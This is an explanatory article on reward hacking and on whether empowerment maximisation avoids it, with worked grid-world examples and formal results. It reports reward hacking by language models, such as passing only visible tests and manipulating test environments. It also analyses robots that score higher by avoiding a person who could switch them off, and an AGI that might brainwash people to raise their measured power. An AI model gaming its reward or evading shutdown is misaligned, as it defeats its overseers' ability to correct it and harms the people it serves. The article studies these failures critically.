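# Reward hacking and empowerment maximisation: whether an information-theoretic objective avoids unintended proxies

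## What reward hacking and empowerment are

Reward hacking occurs when an artificial agent scores highly on the objective its designers gave it but fails to do what they wanted. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent, or a person, can control what happens next. Computing it requires no description of a task, so some researchers have proposed training agents on empowerment instead of a task-specific reward.

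### States, actions, policies and rewards

In a simple example, a robot assists a person who lives in a small building. The building has two square rooms, each a grid of nine cells, with a door between them. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment: the robot's cell, the person's cell, and whether the door is open or shut. If the robot and the person can share a cell, there are 18 × 18 × 2 = 648 states.

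An action is something an agent can do in one time step. The person can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and a move into a wall leaves the person in the same place. The robot has the same five actions and a sixth, which opens the door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and training adjusts the robot's policy to raise the total reward the robot accumulates, usually with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones.

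Writing the reward function is the hard part. Suppose the designers want a clean building. The robot can't measure cleanliness directly, so they give it one point for every step in which its camera shows no mess. That rule is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that the robot can earn the maximum reward by closing its eyes and never cleaning anything.

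The same paper uses a second cleaning robot to illustrate Goodhart's law. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. In its usual wording, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Normally, a robot that cleans more uses more bleach, so bleach consumption looks like a fair measure of work done. But a robot rewarded for using bleach may pour it down the drain. The correlation held for the behaviour the designers had seen, but training moved the robot to behaviour they had not seen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, the proxy score and the real quality of the answers rise together. Stronger optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs, whose quality the proxy measures poorly.

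Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by comparing a true reward function with a proxy. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Cleaning only the attic then has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 2. A robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises its proxy score but lowers the true value. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable if at least one such switch exists among the policies the robot might follow. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, allows no such switch as long as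 the robot picks a definite set of rooms. However, they also proved that this kind of safety disappears once the robot may follow any randomised policy.

Hackability in this sense means that a bad switch is possible, and in practice training often leads to one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, counts several mechanisms as reward hacking, including exploiting a learned reward, writing code that passes only the visible tests, and manipulating the test environment. It cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models on a benchmark of such exploits, where the exploit rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, the variant trained with heavy reinforcement learning. The survey treats this result as suggestive because it covers only one family of models.

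Pouring bleach down the drain is gaming, because the meter reads correctly but the designers rewarded the wrong thing. An agent can also interfere with the sensors, code or people that produce the score, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call reward tampering. A better reward function can in principle fix gaming, but preventing tampering requires more secure software and hardware. The boundary between the two is blurry. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot changes what its reward function receives even by turning its head, so they count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the variation the designers intended. Whether the robot with closed eyes is tampering therefore depends on what its designers intended.

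Many designers no longer write the reward function by hand. In reward learning, they infer it from people's behaviour, comparisons or ratings, then train an agent to optimise it. In Leike and colleagues' version, a model learns from a user's feedback which outcomes the user favours, and supplies the reward while the agent trains.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Empowerment rests on three quantities from the mathematical theory of communication, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. The first is entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

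H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all the possible values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, five equally likely outcomes have log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, and a foregone conclusion has none.

Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another. For an action A and the state S that follows it,

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S | A) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. If the person is in the middle cell of a room and chooses among the five actions with equal probability, an observer who doesn't know the choice faces five equally likely outcomes, or 2.32 bits of uncertainty. H(S | A) is zero because moves in this building never fail, so the mutual information is 2.32 bits.

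If the person is in a corner away from the door, two of the four moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so only three distinct outcomes remain. With all five actions still equally likely, the person stays in the corner three times in five and reaches each of the two open neighbours one time in five, which gives 1.37 bits of mutual information. The mutual information is highest, at log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, when each open move has a probability of one third and the three actions that lead nowhere share the remaining third, because the three outcomes are then equally likely.

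In information theory, a channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of inputs can achieve. Capacity therefore depends only on the channel, unlike mutual information, which also depends on how the sender chooses inputs.

Unreliable controls have a lower capacity. Give the person a lamp with two buttons, on and off, and suppose that one press in ten leaves the lamp in the opposite condition, with no sign that anything went wrong. The capacity is 1 bit minus the entropy of the failure:

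1 − [0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9)] = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

The capacity is less than 0.9 bits because an observer of the lamp cannot tell which presses failed. If the lamp flashed red at every failure, the observer could work out which button was pressed by reversing the reading on those presses, and the capacity would be the full 1 bit. At a failure rate of one half, the lamp's state is independent of the button, and the capacity is zero.

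Randomness that the agent does not control adds nothing to the figure either. If a screen in the room shows one of eight patterns at random at every step, and the pattern counts as part of the state, the person in the middle cell faces 5 × 8 = 40 equally likely outcomes. The entropy of the outcome rises from 2.32 to 5.32 bits. But knowing the action does not help to predict the pattern, so H(S | A) also rises, from 0 to 3 bits, and the difference is still 2.32 bits. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same subtraction to explain what behaviour the measure encourages: the first term favours states from which the agent can reach many outcomes, and the second favours actions with predictable results.

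### The definition of empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in two 2005 papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment*. Both open with the complaint that engineers had to design and tweak a new utility function for every system and task. The three researchers looked for one function that would serve any agent with sensors and a body. They thought animals that strive for dominance and people who strive for money had something in common with players of the board game Othello, who do well to keep many moves available. They summarised the principle informally as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

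Formally, they treat the world as a channel. The agent's actions are the input and its later sensor reading is the output, and empowerment is the capacity of that channel. For a horizon of n steps,

Eₙ = max over p(aⁿ) of Σ p(aⁿ) p(s | aⁿ) log₂ [ p(s | aⁿ) / p(s) ]

Here aⁿ is a particular sequence of n actions, starting now, and p(aⁿ) is the probability that the agent picks it. The sensor reading at the end of the n steps is s, and p(s | aⁿ) is the probability of that reading if the agent carries out the sequence, which the environment determines. The probability of the reading averaged over all the sequences the agent might pick is p(s). The sum runs over every sequence and every reading, and the maximum is over every possible way of assigning probabilities to the sequences. The ratio inside the logarithm compares how likely a reading is after one sequence with how likely it is overall.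 If the agent's choice makes no difference to the reading, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and empowerment is zero, however many actions the agent has.

When actions never fail, the formula for empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. This makes the one-step empowerment of the person in the building easy to tabulate.

| Cell | Distinct outcomes | Empowerment |
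|---|---|---|
| Middle of a room | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Beside one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |

Klyubin and colleagues ran the same calculation on larger grids. On an infinite open floor, an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, or 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. In a walled maze of a hundred cells, they found one-step values ranging from 1 bit, at a dead end with a single way out, to 2.32 bits.

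They also measured empowerment with a box on the open floor. Far from the box, five-step empowerment was log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A box that the agent could not move blocked some paths and slightly lowered empowerment nearby, to a minimum of 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now controlled the box's position as well as its own. When they removed the pushable box from what the agent sensed, empowerment became the same everywhere, even though the agent could still push the box. The original definition thus measures control as the agent perceives it, though much of the later work uses the state of the environment as the output instead.

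If the horizon n is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, all positions score the same. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (Schneider, Krug and colleagues, 2025) found a nearly uniform map at 32 steps in a small grid, and proposed adding up the values for many horizons, with smaller weights on the longer ones. Long horizons also take more computation. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is an exact method for noisy channels, but it quickly becomes infeasible as the horizon grows, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes. In anything much bigger than a toy building, researchers have to approximate empowerment with an estimator, usually a trained neural network.

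### Whose empowerment, and which kind

In the 2005 papers, the formula measures the control of the agent that acts, here called own empowerment. When the robot is in the middle of a room, its one-step own empowerment is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits, a little more than the person's 2.32 bits, because the robot can also work the door.

Human empowerment applies the same formula to the person whom the robot is meant to assist. The input is now the person's actions, and the robot's behaviour becomes part of the channel. Suppose the horizon is seven steps, enough to walk between any two cells in the building, and the outcome is the person's position. If the door is shut and the robot leaves it shut, the person can reach 9 cells, which gives an empowerment of 3.17 bits. If the robot opens the door, the person can reach all 18 cells, which gives 4.17 bits. A robot that maximises human empowerment therefore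 has a reason to open the door, even if it has no estimate of whether the person wants to go through. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) contrasts objectives based on what people are able to bring about with "assistance games", in which the machine forms beliefs about the person's actual goals and acts on those beliefs.

A robot can increase its own empowerment without increasing the person's, for example by keeping sole control of the door. A claim that an agent "maximises empowerment" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose empowerment is maximised.

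A second ambiguity concerns the maximum in the formula. Capacity measures what someone could do by choosing actions in the most informative way. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) stress that this ideal chooser is only a device for scoring a state, not a prediction of what the person will do. Their version is also broader than the original by Klyubin and colleagues, which fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and counts only the final reading. It lets the person react to events along the way and counts the entire path of states.

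Much of the work on assistants measures empowerment without maximising over ways of choosing actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines effective empowerment as the mutual information between a person's next several actions and the state at the end of them, under the behaviour that actually occurs. Belikov calls the corresponding quantity for a learning agent on-policy empowerment. It can't exceed the capacity, because the capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing actions, including the actual one, but it can be much lower. A person in the middle cell has an effective empowerment of 1 bit if they move left half the time and otherwise stay put, and 0 bits if they always move left. Their potential empowerment is 2.32 bits in both cases, because the room is the same.

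Yang and colleagues illustrate their measure with two agents in locked rooms, only one of which has a key. They write that the agent with the key has higher effective empowerment even if it does not choose to leave. This fits the capacity better than their own formula, under which a key that the agent never uses adds nothing to its effective empowerment. The difference matters for training, because a rise in effective empowerment may mean that the person has gained options or only that they have started to behave in more varied ways.

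If the designers replace the task reward with any of these quantities, they don't have to specify what a clean building looks like or what the person wants from the other room. But the robot still trains on a number, while the designers want a useful robot or a person who is free to live as he or she likes. The question is whether an agent can raise its empowerment score while becoming less useful or leaving the person less free, and, if it can, whether the danger is smaller than with a reward function learned from people.

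## Why empowerment was expected to avoid reward hacking

The robot that closes its eyes gets full reward because its designers based the reward on camera images when they wanted a clean room. Proponents of empowerment attribute this failure to the hand-written task reward, and argue that doing without one removes the chance of specifying it wrongly. They add that control over one's surroundings helps with almost any goal, so a measure of control can stand in for goals that nobody has specified. Empowerment also depends on how the world responds to the agent's actions, not on the judgement of a human rater whom the agent might mislead.

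### One utility function for every agent

Klyubin and colleagues proposed a single utility function for all agents. They hypothesised that, in evolution, such a "local and universal utility function" helps individuals survive. By "local" they meant that an animal could compute it without a complete history or knowledge of the whole world.

Klyubin and colleagues tested whether one formula could fit different bodies by simulating an agent on a grid with a signal source at the centre. An evolutionary search favoured designs with high four-step empowerment. When the agent's movements were fixed and its sensor could evolve, agents near the source evolved sensors that registered their displacement from it, while distant agents evolved sensors that registered only its direction. When the sensor was fixed and the movements could evolve, the search left distant agents with only the two or three moves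 that made a difference. The search was given no definition of a good sensor or a good set of moves. Klyubin and colleagues considered it the measure's greatest power that it "does not require one to externally assign meaning to the states".

Because empowerment assigns no meaning to states, it gives useless control the same credit as useful control. The same paper contains an example of this drawback. Eyes are useless to an animal that lives in total darkness, so selection for empowerment would remove them. But if the animal can produce a flash that its eyes can see, selection for empowerment would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

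### Three measures in place of Asimov's laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017), Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani applied empowerment to robots that work beside people. Under the three laws, which come from a 1942 story by Isaac Asimov, a robot may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that rule, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two laws. Salge and Polani objected that lawyers argue over what "harm" means and that a robot doesn't understand the word. They replaced each law with a channel capacity that the robot tries to raise through its own actions.

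| Heuristic | Input of the channel | Output of the channel | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The person's actions | The person's later sensor readings | First (protect people) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's actions | The robot's later sensor readings | Second (obey) |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's later sensor readings | Third (protect itself) |

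Their simulations mapped how each score varied with the robot's position. In one, a laser beam blocked a simulated person's path but could not damage the robot. Human empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, which let the person pass, and this peak appeared only when the person was near the beam. The score was low when the robot was right beside the person, where it would be an obstacle. The robot had no rules about lasers or keeping out of people's way.

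In another simulation, a safety switch turned the robot off whenever the person came close. Robot empowerment was zero inside that distance, so a robot that followed this score alone would keep away from people. Transfer empowerment had the opposite effect, because it was slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person could stop the robot or leave it running by taking a step. When Salge and Polani made the robot copy the person whenever it had a clear view of them, transfer empowerment rose wherever it had that view, because the person's movements now moved the robot too.

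Empowerment also accounts for injury without an added penalty, because a dead or disabled agent cannot bring anything about and so has zero empowerment. With a task reward, designers have to add a penalty for destroying the robot or hurting the person, and they may forget it or set it too low.

Salge and Polani thought human empowerment was best suited to preventing obstruction and immediate harm. Despite their paper's title, they did not offer the heuristics as a complete account of ethical behaviour. Designers still have to choose the time horizon. A robot with a short horizon might stop a bullet, but it would have no reason to accept a small restriction today that prevents serious damage in ten years. Designers also have to decide which of the person's senses to model. If the model contains only the person's position, the robot will protect only the person's mobility.

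Someone also has to choose how to weight the three scores. Salge and Polani describe a computer game in which a companion character maximised a weighted sum of empowerment scores. When enemies threatened both the companion and the human player, the companion saved itself first and then killed the enemies. This breaks Asimov's order of priority, but they thought it might suit a player who had health to spare and preferred to keep the companion. They conjectured, but did not test in their simulations, that human empowerment alone would balance these priorities correctly over a long enough horizon, because a working robot preserves the person's later options.

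### Cannell's argument for empowering people

Jacob Cannell, who blogs about AI and neuroscience, extended the case from household robots to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he wrote that safe AI does not have to learn a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us." He set out his argument as four statements, at least one of which must be true, and expected readers to reject three of them and so accept the fourth.

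The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for nearly any long-term goal. Health, money and knowledge, for example, help people with very different plans. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Cannell's case for empowering people depends mainly on the first claim, which theorems on power-seeking support under certain conditions.

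He then assumes that an approximate drive for empowerment would be useful to an AGI. As evidence, he cites simulated agents that, driven only by empowerment, used keys, blocked lava and escaped predators. Finally, he assumes that an AGI will learn models of itself and of other agents, which he thinks it needs to predict the world.

Cannell concludes that a selfish AGI and an altruistic one would differ in only one component. Both would predict possible futures, locate a particular agent in each, estimate that agent's empowerment and choose the plan with the highest estimate. The selfish AGI would locate itself, and the altruistic one would locate the people it serves. He infers that almost any technical obstacle to building the altruistic version would also apply to the selfish one.

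Even if every premise is true, this shows only that the two designs are similar. To show that the altruistic one is safe, Cannell also needs the claim that maximising people's empowerment gives them what they want. The designs are also less similar than they look, because the same error has different consequences in each. A selfish AGI with a slightly wrong estimator ends up with less power than it could have had, whereas a human-empowering AGI with the same estimator may do something to people that they hate.

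Cannell defends the missing claim in his answer to a question about Goodhart's law. Over a long enough period, he argues, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals converge on a single path, and empowerment estimates that path directly. Replying to a comment on the essay, he wrote this as a limit:

lim (β → 1) f( Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ) ≈ f( Σ βᵗ V(wₜ) )

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, P measures power, V measures what the person values, and f is a planner that returns the best plan. The discount factor β sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. As β approaches 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Cannell claims that the plan that maximises power then becomes the plan that maximises value, for a wide class of values though not all.

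In the comments on the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted three separate claims, one of which was that an AGI will have learned a robust concept of empowerment. Byrnes said he himself had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. Cannell answered that designers would make the empowerment measure the AGI's core objective, so they would not depend on a concept it happened to learn.

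Another claim is that training can produce an AGI that aims to empower humanity. Byrnes wanted to see the exact training signal before accepting this. A person upset by someone else's helplessness can remove the discomfort by helping, by not thinking about the other person, or by no longer caring about them.

Byrnes's remaining doubt was whether the result would be good, and this doubt bears most directly on reward hacking. He expected an AGI that maximised his empowerment to make him accumulate resources without spending them, and to make him want to live that way. He asked Cannell to compare two cases. In the first, the AGI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the second, it brainwashes the person on Monday to want more power, so that they gather resources more effectively from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes couldn't see how the formula would favour the first.

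Cannell replied that an AGI more capable than people would do better to generate the wealth itself. This explains why brainwashing might be inefficient, but not why the objective would count it as a loss. He even accepted that human minds could eventually become the limit on human empowerment, and that the AGI would then try to change them, although he expected such changes to be in people's long-term interest. As for hoarding, he conceded that short-term wants need a separate learned model, which is why his title includes the word "almost".

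### An empowerment score is still a reward

More recent proposals put more weight on how hard it is to learn what people want. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* avoids estimating people's goals because those goals change and an observer cannot reliably identify them. Its robot still needs a model of how people would behave under each possible goal.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), which trains language-model assistants to increase a person's empowerment, presents the method as an alternative to fitting an assistant to a set of preferences. But it also describes the empowerment objective as a proxy for the human's reward function. Salge and Polani similarly call empowerment a "pseudo-utility", a number attached to each state that the agent tries to increase. In reinforcement learning, a function that assigns such numbers is a reward function, whether the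 designers chose the numbers by hand or derived them from channel capacity. General results about proxy rewards therefore apply to empowerment.

The most relevant result is the theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which needs hackability in symbols. Let J(π) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it follows policy π, with J₁ for the proxy and J₂ for what the designers want. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies π and π′ such that

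J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Skalse and colleagues do not apply their theorem to empowerment, so the examples below are inferences from it.

Suppose a person in a wheelchair likes to sit in a small dead-end room. From there the person can stay or leave, which makes two outcomes, or 1 bit. The hall outside offers four outcomes, or 2 bits. The person values each step in the small room at 1 and each step in the hall at 0. An assistant drives the wheelchair, and its reward at each step is the empowerment figure for the wheelchair's location, read from a floor plan. If the person spends a share p of the time in the hall, the averages per step are:

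- empowerment score: 1 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 1 + p bits
- value to the person: 1 × (1 − p) + 0 × p = 1 − p

More time in the hall always raises the score and lowers the value. People do choose places with few options. A commenter on Cannell's essay gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree.

If Cannell's limit is meant to cover every kind of preference, the example is also a counterexample to it. The highest-scoring plan keeps the person in the hall for ever, while the person's preferred plan is to stay in the small room for ever. Neither plan changes as β approaches 1. The hall is a good place from which to reach the small room, but this assistant is never rewarded for letting the person enter it. The two plans would agree only if the assistant stopped collecting options at some point and let the person use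 them, and nothing in the empowerment score sets that point.

### Why almost every pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, and all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random. A pair of reward functions is then unhackable only if one is trivial, so that every policy earns the same total reward, or if the two are equivalent, so that they rank all policies in the same order.

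The reason is geometric. The total for a policy can be written as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy does so. Treat these visit counts as coordinates, so that each policy is a point in space. Since J is a weighted sum of the coordinates, policies with equal totals lie on a flat surface, and a given reward function has a whole stack of such surfaces, all parallel.

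Through any point inside the region that the stochastic policies fill, each of the two reward functions has a surface of constant value. If the surfaces cross, they divide the space around the point into four wedges, and in one wedge the proxy is higher and the true value is lower than at that point. Because the region is solid, some available policy lies in that wedge. The only exception is when the surfaces coincide and both rewards increase in the same direction, which makes the two reward functions equivalent.

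Random choices matter here. In a modified version of the example, the person is equally happy in the small room and the hall, and there is also a locked cupboard where the person can do nothing and is miserable.

| Where the person spends the time | Average empowerment | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboard | 0 bits | 0 |
| Small room | 1 bit | 1 |
| Hall | 2 bits | 1 |
| 40% cupboard, 60% hall | 1.2 bits | 0.6 |

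If the assistant must pick one place and stay there, no switch raises the score while lowering the value. But if it can mix places, switching from the small room to the mixture in the last row raises the score and lowers the value.

Skalse and colleagues also showed that the theorem still holds if one considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that hardly randomise, because each of these sets still contains a solid region. It does not hold for finite sets. For any reward function and any finite set of policies with at least two different patterns of visits, there is a second, non-trivial reward function that is unhackable with the first but not equivalent to it. But there is no reason to expect empowerment to be that second function.

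The theorem is a particular problem for a universal measure such as empowerment. The hall scores 2 bits whatever its occupant wants. If one resident prefers the small room and another prefers the hall, a single score cannot rank the assistant's policies in both residents' order. A non-trivial empowerment score is therefore hackable for at least one of them, because of the same universality that attracted Klyubin and colleagues. A very long horizon can avoid this if it gives every place the same score, but the reward is then trivial and gives the assistant no guidance. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked, and empowerment omits those values by design.

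Skalse and colleagues stress, however, that their definition is strict, since it counts any change of policy that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, even one that training may never find. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that empowerment is safe to maximise, but only experiments can show how often maximising it leads to reward hacking.

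### When the score depends on the assistant's policy

The theorem applies directly when empowerment is a fixed function of the state. This is true of an agent's own empowerment if the horizon is fixed and the environment always responds in the same way. It is also true of human empowerment calculated from a floor plan.

Human empowerment as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define it does not qualify, because they average over the robot's actions according to the robot's policy. In the two-room building, the same state with the door shut scores one bit more if the robot's policy is to open the door than if its policy is to leave it alone. The assistant's total is then

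Σ E(s | π) × F(s)

where E(s | π) is the person's empowerment in state s given the assistant's policy π, and F(s) counts visits to that state. Both factors change with the policy, so the total is no longer a weighted sum with fixed weights. Surfaces of equal score can curve, and Skalse and colleagues' proof no longer works.

This dependence helps in the wheelchair example. If the assistant always drives the person back to the hall, the person's attempts to go elsewhere achieve nothing, and their empowerment falls. The floor plan did not show that interference. But a proxy is hackable if it misranks even one pair of policies. Suppose the assistant knocks a second doorway into the small room and otherwise leaves the person alone. The person can now stay or leave by either doorway, so one-step empowerment rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, but the person has lost the secluded room they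 liked.

A local version of the geometric argument also holds. Where the score varies smoothly with the policy, it is approximately linear over small changes. If the score and the person's value do not increase in exactly the same direction at that point, some small change of policy raises the score and lowers the value. This too is an inference and not a published theorem, and it does not cover points where the score is flat or changes abruptly.

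### Which causes of reward hacking remain

Replacing the task reward with empowerment removes mistakes in describing the task. A cleaning robot, for example, would not be rewarded for how much bleach it uses or for cleaning a list of rooms that omits the kitchen. Empowerment also removes the human rater. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the learned reward model. An empowerment score does not depend on whether anyone thinks the robot has done its job.

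Designers can still make mistakes in choosing whose empowerment counts, over what horizon and for which outcomes, and in weighing one person's empowerment against another's. Reward tampering also remains possible. An agent rewarded for influencing its own sensor readings might score well by using a mirror or, in a text environment, an echo command (both are Cannell's examples).

The score also still differs from what people want, and this gap is harder to close. If a cleaning robot skips the kitchen, its designers can add the kitchen to the reward function. But the designers of an assistant that keeps the wheelchair in the hall may find no error in the calculation, because the floor plan is accurate and the hall does offer 2 bits. To correct the assistant, they need to know that the person prefers the small room, and they had hoped not to need that kind of information.

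## An agent that maximises its own empowerment

The assistant that kept the wheelchair in the hall raised its score in a way its designers had not intended. An agent that maximises its own empowerment can do harm without such a loophole. Its designers reward it for control over what happens next, so when it takes control away from people, it is doing what they trained it to do. This is still reward hacking if the designers wanted something else, such as a useful robot, but computing empowerment more accurately won't fix it.

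### Corners, keys and lava

In the two-room building, the robot has 2 bits of one-step empowerment in a corner away from the door and 2.58 bits in the middle of a room, so it leaves the corner. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) reports a similar calculation for an 8 × 8 grid with internal walls. Empowerment was high at the gaps in the walls, where the agent's choices strongly affect how soon it can reach other cells. Amodei and colleagues point out that keys also attract such an agent, because a key lets it out of a locked room.

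These agents also avoid death, because a dead agent has zero empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes experiments in which an agent could dig and build in a small world with spreading lava. At each step, the agent took the action that led to the highest 15-step empowerment. One agent built an island in the lava, and another dug tunnels.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, obtained richer behaviour in Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game. They trained one policy to carry out many distinguishable skills, and used these to estimate how much control the agent had from a given state. They then trained a second policy to reach the states with the highest estimates. The agents gathered wood, made tools, built shelters when enemies appeared at night, and killed or dodged zombies. They unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's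 22 achievements per run, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that also ignored the game's rewards. Ji and colleagues counted only control over the agent's inventory. If they had included its health, the agent could have gained empowerment from skills that harmed it.

A zombie and a person who can reach an off switch both threaten the agent's score, because either can end the agent's control.

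### Off switches and rivals

A robot that is switched off has zero empowerment, the lowest possible score, because mutual information can't be negative. This is why maximising only the robot's empowerment favoured keeping away from people in Salge and Polani's safety-switch simulation.

Suppose the person can reach the robot's switch in the middle of a room but not in one of the corners. In the middle, at each step, the person permanently switches the robot off with probability q before it acts. The robot's one-step empowerment there is

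(1 − q) × log₂ 6 bits

compared with 2 bits in the corner. The corner scores higher once q exceeds about 23%. But a shutdown also costs the robot its score at every later step. If the robot adds up future scores and counts each step at 99% of the one before, it does better to stay in the corner once q exceeds about 0.3%.

In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge described similar caution in the game companion that protected both itself and the player. Its model treated the player's actions as random, which meant the player might shoot it at any moment. The companion was therefore "very afraid of you", in Salge's words, and stayed where the player could not kill it. Salge's team then changed the model to assume that the player would never do anything that removed the companion's empowerment. That assumption is reasonable for a game companion.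 A household robot with the same assumption would have no reason to hide from its owner, but only because its model wrongly ruled out the owner switching it off.

Agents that share a world can also reduce each other's control. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, simulated two pendulums joined at their tips by an elastic tendon. Each agent applied torque at its own hinge and maximised control over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, and the tendon then held back the weaker one. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the upright position, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. Neither objective includes a term for dominance, but each counts the other agent's actions as noise, so each agent has a reason to limit what the other can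 do.

An empowerment maximiser will not necessarily come into conflict with other agents. Belikov notes that it can get stuck playing with one controllable object that has many states, which may be harmless. Other agents can disrupt this by making outcomes less predictable or by competing for resources, so the maximiser has to find new sources of control or defend the ones it has. But the agents might also settle into each controlling its own object.

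### Power as a means to other goals

An agent may seek power even if its reward function doesn't mention it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of this claim for environments with finitely many states and actions. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

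POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in state s, V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect if it starts there, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did not choose, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end, which the agent can never leave, has a POWER of 1/2. In the limit as γ approaches 1, a state that leads to a choice of two dead ends has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such random numbers.

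The theorem depends on a symmetry. Suppose a robot can either let someone switch it off for good or stay on and settle in the kitchen or the bedroom. Suppose also that it maximises only its long-run average reward, and that the three final states have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two make shutdown optimal and four make staying on optimal. Swapping the rewards of "off" and the kitchen turns each reward function that favours shutdown into a different one that favours staying on, so the reward functions that favour shutdown can't outnumber the others.

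When later rewards count for less, everything the agent could do after one action must have such a copy among the things it could do after the other. Turner and colleagues call this condition hard to satisfy. For long-run average reward, only the states or cycles where the agent can end up must match, and they do in many environments. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possible endings, so most reward functions for the game make it optimal not to die immediately.

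"Most" here means most of the ways to rearrange rewards among states. The theorem does not give the probability that a designer will choose a reward function that leads to power-seeking, since designers try to choose good ones. It also covers only optimal policies in fully observed environments. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the result to a wide range of decision procedures that are not optimal.

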